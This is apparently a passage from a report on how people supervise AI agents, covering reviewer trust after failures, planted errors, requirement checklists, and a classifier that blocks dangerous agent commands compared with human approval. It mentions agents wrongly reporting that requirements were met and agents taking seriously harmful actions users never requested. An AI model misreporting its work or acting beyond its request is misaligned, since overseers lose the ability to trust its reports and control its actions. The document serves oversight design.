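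Seeing the agent fail had a briefer effect. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, but the result suggests that a single success can be enough to restore people's trust.

A supervisor could use both effects by planting known errors in the work and telling the reviewer afterwards which ones they missed. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. If this raised the detection probability in the example run from 28% to 51%, the combined loss from inspections and delay would fall by about 49 reviewer-minutes over eight hours. Planting errors would be worthwhile if preparing, finding and removing them took less time than that. The errors should go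 into a copy so a missed one can't reach the real database.

Planted errors also let the supervisor measure the detection probability, but a precise estimate takes many of them. If a reviewer finds five out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the estimate will not apply to errors like the misread dates.

Better summaries have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first tried three designs on twelve people. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked the agent's claims to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart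 shows little except the process.

The researchers then built the checklist into the full log and tested it on twelve other people. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, and the averages imply that people again caught 13 of 24 wrong answers. The small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. People who found an error took 230 seconds instead of 271, but those who missed one were more confident, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The researchers had prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so the checklist showed a green tick for any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting. A supervisor who uses such a checklist should have something other than the agent fill it in.

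There is less evidence on shorter segments. In the trial by Zhou and colleagues, people confirmed each piece of work faster when they had fewer steps to consider, but this doesn't show they missed fewer errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and adding deliberate pauses, which might help with fatigue but wouldn't help a reviewer choose which test to run.

The largest measured improvement came from replacing the human check. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed, compared with the roughly 16 expected if the two checks were independent. Adding human approval to the classifier would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, while bringing back all the approval prompts.

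Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own mode. The classifier is designed to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. An agent that misreads a date column while writing to the right table isn't doing any of these obviously enough to be blocked.

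Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the example run, a classifier would therefore check the hundreds of routine commands, and the reviewer would handle only the deletion and the scheduled inspections. At each inspection, the reviewer should run a test that would fail if the agent had made a particular mistake. One such test is looking up a customer born on the 25th of a month.
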